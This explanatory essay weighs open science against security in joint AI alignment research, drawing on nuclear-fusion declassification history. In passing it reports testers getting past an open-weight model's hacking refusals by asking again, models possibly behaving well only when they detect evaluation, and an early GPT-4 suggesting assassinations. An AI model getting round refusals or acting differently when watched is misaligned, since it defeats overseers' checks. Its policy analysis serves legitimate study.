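# Open-science collaborations under security requirements, and the prospects for joint AI alignment research

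## What open science and security each require

In open science, researchers publish their methods, data and results so that anyone competent can check and use them. Most university researchers aim for something close to this. Much other research stays closed, because a government fears what a foreign power or a terrorist might do with it, or because a company profits from knowing something its competitors do not. Nuclear physicists have done both open and closed research since the 1940s, and academic cryptographers, who study codes, have done both since the 1970s.

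AI researchers now face the same conflict, and it seriously affects alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend, and on testing whether they do. Suppose a company reports that its newest model follows instructions and does not deceive its users. People in other companies and countries have a stake in whether that is true, and many of them will not accept the claim without outside verification, meaning a check by people who neither work for nor answer to the company. Such a check usually requires some kind of access, which security rules restrict.

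### What openness does for research

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to. They judge claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of the claimant's nationality or standing. They treat findings as common property, so secrecy breaches the norm. Science as an institution rewards disinterested work, whatever scientists' private motives. Scientists also suspend judgment until the evidence is in.

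These norms help to correct errors. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because scientists expect other experts to test what they publish, not because they are unusually honest. Under that scrutiny, he argued, a false claim has little chance of lasting. He gave no count of frauds, so this is an argument about incentives. A chemist who publishes a procedure knows that a rival may soon repeat it to see whether it gives the same result. This is called replication, and it catches honest mistakes as well as fraud.

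Credit also depends on publication. In Merton's account, the only property a scientist keeps in a discovery is recognition for it, and other scientists cannot recognise work they have not seen. This is a practical problem for secret laboratories. *Secrecy Versus Openness*, the Belfer Center's proceedings of a 1999 Harvard workshop on the US Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons laboratories, records the argument that the laboratories could not recruit and keep first-rate scientists unless they let them talk to outside colleagues and publish where possible.

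Open science also speeds up research. When teams share their results, a second team need not collect the same data again, and a third can use the data in ways the first never thought of. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave these benefits as one of its reasons for adopting a Recommendation on Open Science. UNESCO's definition is broader than the one used here and includes, for example, public participation in research and dialogue with indigenous knowledge. The parts that matter for security are the papers, data, software and hardware designs, because an adversary could use them.

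### Three things "open" can mean

People who argue about openness often mean different things by it. In the weakest sense, research is open if anyone can download the paper for free. UNESCO holds that a paywalled paper is not open even in this sense.

In a stronger sense, open science means that anyone can reproduce the result, which takes far more than the paper. Where software is part of the research, UNESCO notes, replication generally requires the code, the data and a specification of the computing environment. Reproducing an experiment on an AI model also requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. If a company withholds them, nobody outside can reproduce its results, even if it publishes a long and candid paper about the model's behaviour.

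The remaining sense is that a qualified outsider may check the result, which can hold without the other two. For example, a family firm that wants a bank loan may say it made a profit last year. An independent accountant goes through the ledgers, counts the stock and signs an opinion. The public cannot read the ledgers, and nobody could rebuild the accounts from the opinion, but the bank now has more than the firm's word to rely on. How much the bank can rely on the opinion depends on the terms of the check. The opinion gives little assurance if the accountant saw only invoices the owner picked out, or if the accountant's contract forbids an unfavourable opinion.

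Merton's account partly supports this restricted kind of checking, because he relied on qualified peers for control and expected experts to abuse their authority more where that control failed. A closed check still uses qualified peers, but the findings are no longer common property and fewer people check them. Anyone can examine a published result, including a graduate student whom no committee would have thought to invite, whereas a closed check relies on one team, and any error that team misses remains undetected.

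Official open-science policy also permits restricted checking. UNESCO asks that access be as open as possible, but accepts proportionate restrictions justified on listed grounds, including national security, confidentiality and intellectual property. Researchers who cannot open their data or code to everyone may still share them with users who meet defined criteria. The equivalent for AI is secure access, which lets outsiders test a model or its records without being able to copy them.

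### Why governments and companies restrict research

The oldest of the modern reasons is to deny a capability to a rival state. According to the Belfer Center's summary, governments have controlled nuclear weapons knowledge to keep a technical lead over other nuclear powers and to stop more countries from joining them. Their main tool is classification, which legally restricts information to people the government has cleared; declassification lifts the restriction. For knowledge held by private organizations, individuals or universities, they use export control, law that requires permission to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national can require permission even at a domestic conference, because it counts as a "deemed export". Research meant for open publication is largely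 exempt.

A second reason is to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. This is difficult because much knowledge is dual-use: it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, though the people who produced it usually had the peaceful ones in mind. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an example from October 2026. The code of the web browser Firefox is public, so a repair to a security flaw, though meant to make users safer, can be visible before they receive the update. GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Prepublication review is the tool aimed most directly at this danger. Researchers submit a paper to an authority or committee, which checks it for dangerous content before publication. Classification and export control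 can also keep knowledge from criminals, but they work poorly on findings that a scientist makes without government money and wants to publish quickly.

Companies protect commercial secrets by not publishing, by binding employees to confidentiality in their contracts, and by letting customers use a product without seeing how it works. They do not have to show that disclosure would endanger anyone. Merton quoted an 1897 US court decision under which an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, and he thought this was incompatible with the scientific norm of common property.

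One act of withholding can serve all of these purposes. A company that keeps its weights secret denies them to foreign governments, criminals and competitors, and an outsider often cannot tell which of the three the company cares about most. The difference matters a good deal to anyone negotiating access. A trade secret loses value over time, and a confidentiality agreement with the checker may be enough to protect it. Neither fact helps much if the company is worried that a thief will copy the file.

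How long a secret is worth keeping also varies by field. Iraq's clandestine weapons programme used documents and technologies dating back to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Participants at the Harvard workshop disagreed about how much would-be weapon-builders were likely to search old archives, but many agreed that the main barrier to building a simple bomb was getting the uranium or plutonium. They also broadly agreed that the Department of Energy was trying to guard too many secrets and should identify the most critical ones and protect those well, an approach its advocates called "higher fences around narrower areas".

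### Why the conflict has reached alignment research

Alignment researchers train models in different ways and compare how they behave, set up situations in which a model could cheat or deceive, examine the computation inside it, and build monitors to catch bad behavior that training didn't remove. An outsider can do some of this by sending a model questions over the internet. Other work requires the model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says this is true of some of its own safety research.

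But the weights are also what an attacker would most want. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix broken safeguards, and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, the downloadable model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

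The nuclear comparison fails here because someone who reads a leaked bomb design still needs plutonium, whereas someone with a model's weights has the working model and needs only computers to run it. AISI put the price of one long run in a simulated attack on a company network at about $46 for the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The developers of the most capable models keep the weights closed, and much of the evidence about whether those models are aligned stays with the developers. Some of this evidence concerns models the public has never used, because developers test models before release and do not release all of them.

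Governments have also started to intervene. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was considering rules for the use of AI in cryptography. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, the rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, says the agency told them to pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the rules could also limit commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Constantin's headline includes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since other people can find the same weakness by themselves.

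None of this is aimed at alignment research, but the companies that paused also do a large part of the world's alignment work. A rule about what their models may discover, and who hears of it first, could easily apply to a safety test that leads to the same kind of discovery. For example, if a model succeeds in a test of whether it will attack a computer system, the test produces a record of how to attack that system.

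### How far open models trail closed ones

One way around the problem would be to do alignment research only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how far these models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on a common index of capabilities and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. AISI and Epoch AI have also made comparisons, some of which cover only hacking skills.

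| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
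| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

The figures come from different tests and do not form a trend line. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. All the figures probably understate how far open models trail the best models in existence, because they count from when a closed model becomes available and, as Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

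A lag of this size means that keeping weights closed gives months of protection. AISI treats the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. This delay is useful, though much shorter than the decades over which governments have guarded bomb designs.

The short lag is mostly good for alignment research. A university group with enough computing power can study a model about as capable as the best public one of three or six months ago, and can publish everything others need to repeat the work. But this work cannot settle a claim about a closed model, because two models with equal scores may have had quite different training, and one may deceive its users where the other does not. A finding about Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence about methods, and perhaps about models in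 general, but determining whether a particular closed model is safe requires examining that model.

### The question, and the decisions it turns on

The usual answer to whether international alignment research can be both verifiable by outsiders and secure against misuse is that it requires a balance. *Open Science as a strategic response to geopolitical and technological developments* (2026), a discussion paper from the Helmholtz Open Science Office of Germany's Helmholtz research association, argues that the benefits of open science require deliberately weighing openness against legitimate security concerns, rather than unrestricted openness or isolation. This principle is reasonable, but it does not specify which files to restrict.

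The designers of a joint programme would first have to decide what to work on, because some alignment results also make models more capable or show how to break their safeguards. Next they would decide what to open, as governments did when they declassified fusion research, and whom to admit, as the founders of CERN, the European physics laboratory, did when they chose its subject and its member states. They would also need rules for publication, and cryptographers and influenza researchers have tried several kinds. Export controls limit who may work together, whatever the founders would prefer. The designers would then have to work out how a rival can check a result without learning the secrets behind it, a problem that British physicists faced at a Soviet fusion machine in 1969 and that outside testers of closed AI models face now. They would choose an institution last, since its form depends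 on the other decisions.

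## Sorting alignment research by what it could give away

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop an unauthorised person from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the case as a precedent for AI. They ask which kinds of AI safety research rival states could share, focusing mainly on the United States and China, whose researchers already collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries.

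Universities and companies have procedures for working with foreigners, but these mostly concern who the partner is. An academic checks a collaborator's name against sanctions lists, and a company reports certain foreign investments to a government committee. Few of the procedures deal with what a particular technology could give away, so Bucknall and colleagues propose four risks to consider.

### Four risks and four areas

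Joint safety research can make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It can also help a rival catch up, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment the rival receives for the project. Some projects could expose secrets about other technology. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it. A partner may also use the project to do harm, perhaps by putting a backdoor (a hidden way in) into shared software.

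Bucknall and colleagues considered how these risks apply to four areas of work. Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for certifying claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

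| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
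| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are judgments, not measurements, and none is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation in any of the areas, but they consider it easier in verification and protocols than in the other two.

Verification rated well because it tests a claim that someone has already made. Examining a model to find out what data it was trained on may reveal more than the owner intended. An examiner learns much less if they receive both the model and a dataset and only check the developer's claim to have trained the model on that data. The parties can agree beforehand which claims to check, and can limit them to matters that both sides know about. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly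 over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it can reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about.

The remaining risks come from building and using the mechanism. The designers of a device that reports on a chip's use may need to know the chip in detail, and inspectors in a data centre may see its security systems as well as its computers. A partner could also hide a flaw in the mechanism and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such mechanisms in public and paying people who find bugs in them. Openness adds to security here, because neither side has much reason to trust a checking device that it cannot inspect.

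Protocols are the easiest area because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Even on some sensitive subjects, countries can write standards together. They do so for cryptography while each keeps its own implementation secret, and Bucknall and colleagues think they could do the same for guarding model weights. Some protocols would still give away something new. According to research that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews, Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. A shared protocol would therefore teach them something, which is presumably the reason to write one. The more practical danger is that states and companies could bend the protocols to their own advantage, as they have often done with international standards.

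Infrastructure is harder to sort because it has many uses. Partners can use a shared computing cluster to run safety experiments or to build something harmful. Sharing it would also make it easier for them to notice what the others were doing. Software for safety research may speed up ordinary AI research too, but probably only slightly, because so much software of this kind already exists.

How much an evaluation could give away depends on its subject. A test of whether a model produces false or biased content reveals no state secrets. A good test of whether it can help build a chemical weapon requires people who know about chemical weapons, and their knowledge goes into the questions. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks,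 and the developers of some reasoning models now build the instruction in. A way to score a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to produce that skill measure their progress.

These four areas leave out much of alignment research, including training methods and interpretability (the study of the computation inside a model). In both, the main worry is about capabilities.

### Capability spillover

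A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did it. Paid workers chatted with a model, which offered two responses at each turn. Some workers chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which response people would favour. They then used reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce responses that the preference model scored highly.

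Many people had expected such training to make models less capable, an effect known as an "alignment tax". Small models did get worse at a wide range of tests. But the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (roughly, weights) improved on almost all of the tests, and models already trained on computer code got better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training. They also warned that researchers who work only with small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. The same warning applies to anyone who uses small models to estimate spillover.

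*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The comparison measures usefulness, which is what customers pay for, rather than raw ability.

RLHF can also serve more than one purpose. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recount the experience of a tester with access to an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had so far trained only to be helpful. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later trained the model to be harmless, and had never planned to release the early version.

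Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which alignment work can speed up AI development. It can make a model more useful, and the developer can spend the extra revenue on training the next one. Researchers may also accidentally discover a better model design. Safety funding can end up paying for capability research, because capability researchers can describe their work as safety research and reasonable people disagree about which it is. Guest and colleagues worried that loosely specified proposals for a "CERN for AI safety" would be particularly prone to this.

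Nobody has a good estimate of how much RLHF sped up AI progress. The blog post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends the work partly by arguing that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good examples, do nearly as well commercially. One commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Both claims are guesses, and the commenter's figure depends on giving RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success.

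The longer-term influence is also hard to trace. Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to language models to align them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and it is now the dominant way to build models that reason and act as agents. In the newer version, the reward comes from checking the result, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, rather than from human preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this version to work from 2022 and 2023 that already rewarded models for correct answers, so the method behind today's most capable systems may not have come from alignment research. Developers of reasoning models still use RLHF among other methods. It probably helped, but the field might well have developed these models without it.

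Funders can at least check whether a project's measure of success is distinct from general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports such a check on dozens of models. The researchers extracted a single score for general capability, which accounted for about 70% of the models' performance across ordinary benchmarks, and calculated how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, so a developer can improve its scores on them just by building a bigger model. A joint programme that used these benchmarks could report progress in safety when it had only kept up with the industry. A high correlation is a reason to ask for another measure, although a low one does not prove that a benchmark is good.

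Sorting by broad field works less well. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe some work as clearly separable from capabilities, including monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, and other work as not clearly separable, including technical alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems. They use interpretability as an example of research that may also enable riskier applications, but later recommend it as an example of work that can be credibly separated. Both statements are reasonable because interpretability covers many different projects.

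Spillover also matters when deciding what to fund, because companies already pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful. Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and charities to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies are more likely to neglect it. In a publicly funded joint programme, the projects that are safest to share will often also be the ones that most need the money.

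### Six projects

The four risks can apply to single projects as well as whole areas. Of the six projects below, four belong to areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated. The interpretability tool and the honesty training do not, and the verdicts on them are more tentative.

| Project | Publish | Share among partners only | Keep national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability tool tested on an open-weight model | Tool, code and results | By-products that make models more efficient, until someone has reviewed them | Nothing |
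| Test for whether models notice they are being evaluated | Method, overall results, retired test items | Test items still in use | Nothing |
| Biological-weapons evaluation | General design and overall verdict | Scoring method and danger thresholds | Questions, answer keys and model outputs |
| Training method for honesty | Method and results, unless general ability rises sharply | Method, for a fixed period, if it does | Nothing |
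| Method for verifying chip use | Procedure, code and prototype design | Results of trials in partners' data centres | Chip designs, known flaws, site security |
| Incident-reporting standard | The whole standard | Reports of problems that nobody has fixed yet | Reports that reveal military or intelligence matters |

Suppose the interpretability tool looks inside a model for signs that the model is saying something it represents as false. Anyone can already download the open-weight model, so the partners share no secret weights, and the work does not involve national secrets. A partner might tamper with the code, but published code is easier to check. The work could also advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues cite a group that found a way for models to handle longer texts and wrote that this "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. But Guest and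 colleagues doubt that such cases matter much overall, since so many people are already trying to build better models. It seems sensible to publish the tool and hold back any unexpected efficiency gain.

A model that detects it is being evaluated may behave well only during the test. To test for this, researchers could give a model the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, and compare its behaviour. None of Bucknall and colleagues' four risks is serious here. Researchers should still withhold the test items, because published items end up in the data used to train new models, which may then recognise them. For the same reason, a partner that builds models should not see the items its models will be tested on. Once the researchers retire a set of items, they can publish it so that outsiders can check the old results.

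In the biological-weapons evaluation, the sensitive material is the test itself. To find out whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, evaluators have to write down what the novice would need to know and what a correct answer looks like. The model's successful answers are as dangerous as the key. Rivals could still agree on how to score such a test and on the result at which a developer must add safeguards, without sharing the questions or answers. Governments that trust each other can go further than the table suggests, and the British and American AI safety institutes have tested models together before release. But when the test is secret, an outside scientist who reads "the model did not reach the threshold" can't tell whether the questions were any good. Checking secret tests takes special arrangements, such as computing environments that keep the test data private,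 and these are still at an early stage.

Training a model to be honest is the hardest case. It is meant to stop the model from deceiving the people in charge of it, but it may also make everyday answers more accurate, which any company would want. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised large models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and the effect grew with model size. A rival could apply a published method at once, so the partners should measure general ability before and after the training, on models of several sizes, and then decide how widely to share the method. If ability rises sharply, they could first give the method only to people who work on safeguards. This follows a suggestion by Guest and colleagues, who concede that such limits make a finding harder to scrutinise and build on, and will often be a mistake. Governments have little reason to keep an honesty method national,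 because doing so would let a rival's systems deceive their operators, and the resulting accidents might spread beyond the rival's borders.

The method for verifying chip use would let an outsider confirm how much computing power a developer had used, and for what. It would not make any model more capable. The partners can publish the procedure and invite the public to attack it, while keeping their own chip designs and data-centre layouts private. Some proposed mechanisms do not depend on the details of the chip, which would make this easier. But the technology is immature and must withstand physical tampering by the chips' owner. Bucknall and colleagues suggest combining it with other measures, such as spot checks on chip shipments.

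An incident-reporting standard defines what counts as an AI incident, what information a report must contain, and who receives it, so sharing the standard gives away nothing sensitive. The reports themselves can be sensitive, because a description of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss incidents the press does not hear about. A shared definition would let each country collect its own confidential reports and still compare totals with other countries.

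### RAND's objection

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organisation, is more cautious. RAND favours starting talks with Chinese experts soon. Earlier contact between specialists helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, and a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. But RAND thinks that technical cooperation on AI safety could spread AI technology itself.

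Some safety methods are directly dual-use. RLHF can train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to promote Chinese Communist Party ideology. Others can be repurposed, as when a test of a model's hacking skill is used to train that skill. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips. RAND also compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which allow people to drive faster. Making an AI system somewhat safer may lead a military to use it in a role for which it is still too unreliable. US officials refused to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they expected it to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

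RAND grants that there is some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these things anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. It therefore recommends nontechnical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks and incident reporting. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it taught, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

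*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, offers a different view. Companies and nations compete, but they also have "areas of mutual interest", meaning research products and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. Examples include certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. On this argument, RAND is right about some safety research, and partners should work together on the rest.

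RAND's objection is stronger for some projects than for others. Its account of RLHF is correct, and the experiments of 2022 support it. A lead of months can matter too, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems. But RAND does not estimate how much any given finding would shorten that lead. An incident-reporting standard would not shorten it at all, while a new training method might shorten it by weeks or more. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed models by only about three months, so there is not much lead left to lose. A short lead could also make each week of it more valuable, and the figure alone does not settle which argument is right.

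The risks of a joint programme should also be compared with what would happen without one. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published their RLHF methods in 2022, and Anthropic also released its helpfulness data. A joint programme that publishes a training method gives a rival no more than a company that publishes the same method. RAND's objection applies more strongly to what partners learn beyond the published work, such as unwritten know-how, unpublished techniques and access to one another's machines. A programme can limit these without giving up technical research.

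The seatbelt argument is harder to limit to technical cooperation, since RAND admits that it also applies to some nontechnical cooperation. In principle, it counts against any safety improvement, including one a country makes for itself. The argument depends on how a particular partner will behave, which is why the United States could share permissive action links with Moscow and refuse them to Pakistan.

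The argument from mutual interest also has weaknesses. Even when two rivals would both gain from a project, a government that worries about its relative position may refuse because the other would gain more. Blomquist and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state would be better off if all of them invested in safety, but each fears that its competitors will spend the money on offensive capabilities. The Singapore Consensus also cites Bucknall and colleagues for its examples, and they put evaluations among the two more difficult areas. The argument therefore holds only for "certain" evaluations, such as a shared test for biased content, and not for a shared test for weapons knowledge.

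Bucknall and colleagues say they did not assess the benefits of working on each area, so a low-risk area may not be a valuable one. This matters because verification and protocols are the areas furthest from alignment itself. They could help rivals confirm how much computing power went into a model and agree on how to report its failures, without making the model any more honest. RAND would have few objections to a programme confined to such work. If the partners also want to make models behave better, they'll have to work on interpretability and training methods, measure the spillover from each project, and accept some of it.

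## Deciding what to declassify: magnetic and laser fusion

Governments have sorted nuclear fusion research in this way twice, with opposite results. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened magnetic fusion research, which all three had pursued in secret. The United States kept much of laser fusion research secret until December 1993. Physicists in both branches hoped to produce energy from the same reaction, and some worked at the same laboratory, Livermore in California. The two cases are therefore a good guide to what governments weigh when deciding whether to open a field.

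### How the two kinds of fusion work

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fusion reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a fast neutron. It needs a temperature of roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it must not touch the walls of its container.

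Magnetic confinement uses a strong magnetic field to keep the plasma away from the walls. Charged particles spiral along the field lines instead of flying straight to the wall, and if the field runs in a ring, they can keep circulating. The process is nothing like an explosion, because the plasma is far thinner than air and the aim is to hold it long enough for fusion to heat it.

Laser fusion does involve a tiny explosion. Lindl (1995), in *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion*, describes a small hollow capsule lined with frozen fuel. A pulse of energy heats the capsule's outer layer, which flies off and pushes the rest inward, as exhaust pushes a rocket. The fuel ignites at the centre and burns in the instant before it blows apart. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together for that instant, so physicists call this inertial confinement.

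The method depends on compression. The share of the fuel that burns is about ρr/(ρr + 6), where ρ is the fuel's density in grams per cubic centimetre and r is its radius in centimetres. Burning a third requires ρr = 3, and the mass of a sphere with that value is proportional to 1/ρ². At the normal density of liquid fuel, the sphere would have a mass of more than 2.5 kilograms and explode with the force of about 70,000 tonnes of TNT. At about 2,000 times that density, a 5-milligram shell is enough. It releases as much energy as about 140 kilograms of TNT, which a reactor chamber can contain.

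A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fusion fuel. The resemblance is closest in "indirect drive", which the US programme concentrated on from 1976. The laser heats the inside of a small metal case, the hohlraum, and X-rays from the case compress the capsule. Sublette (1995), in *Review of ICF Article*, describes thermonuclear weapons as essentially enormous systems of this kind. Laser fusion grew out of work that the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls began in the late 1950s, before the laser existed, to design the smallest possible fusion explosion.

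### Three secret programmes

Magnetic fusion also had a military purpose at first. Neutrons from fusion can turn other materials into the ingredients of bombs, a process called breeding. In 1951 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that a large magnetic reactor could make up to 100 grams of tritium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) concludes that this prospect persuaded the Soviet government to fund the research. American officials kept their own work secret with the same possibility in mind, according to a history published by the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference, an annual meeting of fusion theorists.

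Both governments launched programmes in 1951. They hurried partly because Argentina's president, Juan Perón, had falsely announced in March that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The American programme became Project Sherwood, a reference to Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, after officials moved money from a closed project in the Hood building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to James Tuck's group at Los Alamos.

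Secrecy was strict, sometimes comic and sometimes cruel. Soviet reports used "goo" for plasma, "altitude" for temperature and "jet" for a magnetic field. In February 1957 the Sherwood scientists met secretly in a Berkeley cinema, which reopened to the public each evening with a double bill of *The Men of Sherwood Forest* and *Top Secret Affair*. The Soviet programme removed a leading theorist, B. I. Davydov, and then dismissed him in 1952 because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

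The machines performed worse than hoped. In July 1952 Soviet experimenters detected neutrons from a "pinch", a device that squeezes plasma by passing a strong current through it. They hoped the neutrons came from fusion caused by heat, but instabilities in the plasma had produced them, and increasing the current did not make the plasma hotter. For years Soviet plasmas rarely got above about 350,000 degrees, less than one per cent of the temperature a reactor needs. Shafranov and colleagues describe more than five years of "profound pessimism".

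### From Harwell to Geneva

Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, responded to the lack of progress by involving more scientists. In 1955 he held a conference on fusion that was still secret but drew scientists from many institutes. One of them, Boris Kadomtsev, gave up weapons work to join the programme and became one of its best theorists. In early 1956 Kurchatov asked the Soviet leadership to declassify all fusion research, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's anniversary booklet *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008). He argued that fusion power would serve only peaceful purposes and that a task of this size called for international cooperation.

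In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin to Britain and lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, on pinch experiments that had been secret until then. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, places the lecture within a Soviet "charm offensive", as this was the first visit by Soviet leaders to the West since the war. The Soviets gave up fairly little by disclosing the work, because pinches had already produced disappointing results at Kurchatov's own institute. But the lecture showed Western physicists that their Soviet counterparts were stuck on the same problems, and K. A. Razumova, a Soviet physicist of the time, recalled that information then "gushed out" of laboratories.

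The American debate was already under way, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), the minutes for 25 September, records it unusually clearly. The Commission ran both the bomb programme and Project Sherwood. Its staff had proposed releasing basic research on fusion and withholding technology important for building a reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance said the purpose was to bring in more scientists, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the work. He and Willard Libby opposed releasing any less than the staff had proposed because they thought it would not achieve this purpose.

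Libby's precedent was gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. The US government had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion soon after the war and kept the engineering secret. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, asked whether publishing the theory had improved the American process. Libby believed it had. Strauss replied that the Russians had probably developed their own process from the same information, so he was not sure publishing it had been a good idea. Both claims can be true, and people have repeated them in some form in most later arguments about openness. The Commission voted three to one to approach Britain about a joint classification guide, with Strauss against.

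The commissioners gave Britain an effective veto by agreeing to take no further step if it rejected their principles. They did not expect Britain to push them to release more, and Vance had heard that the British atomic authority was divided and might want to release somewhat less than the Americans did. British pressure became more important in January 1958, when Harwell announced fusion in its ZETA machine. The claim was wrong, but Curli thinks it sped up declassification. According to the newspaper report *Considerable Progress*, Strauss told reporters that month that papers from both countries would appear within weeks, though practical fusion power was still "years and years" away.

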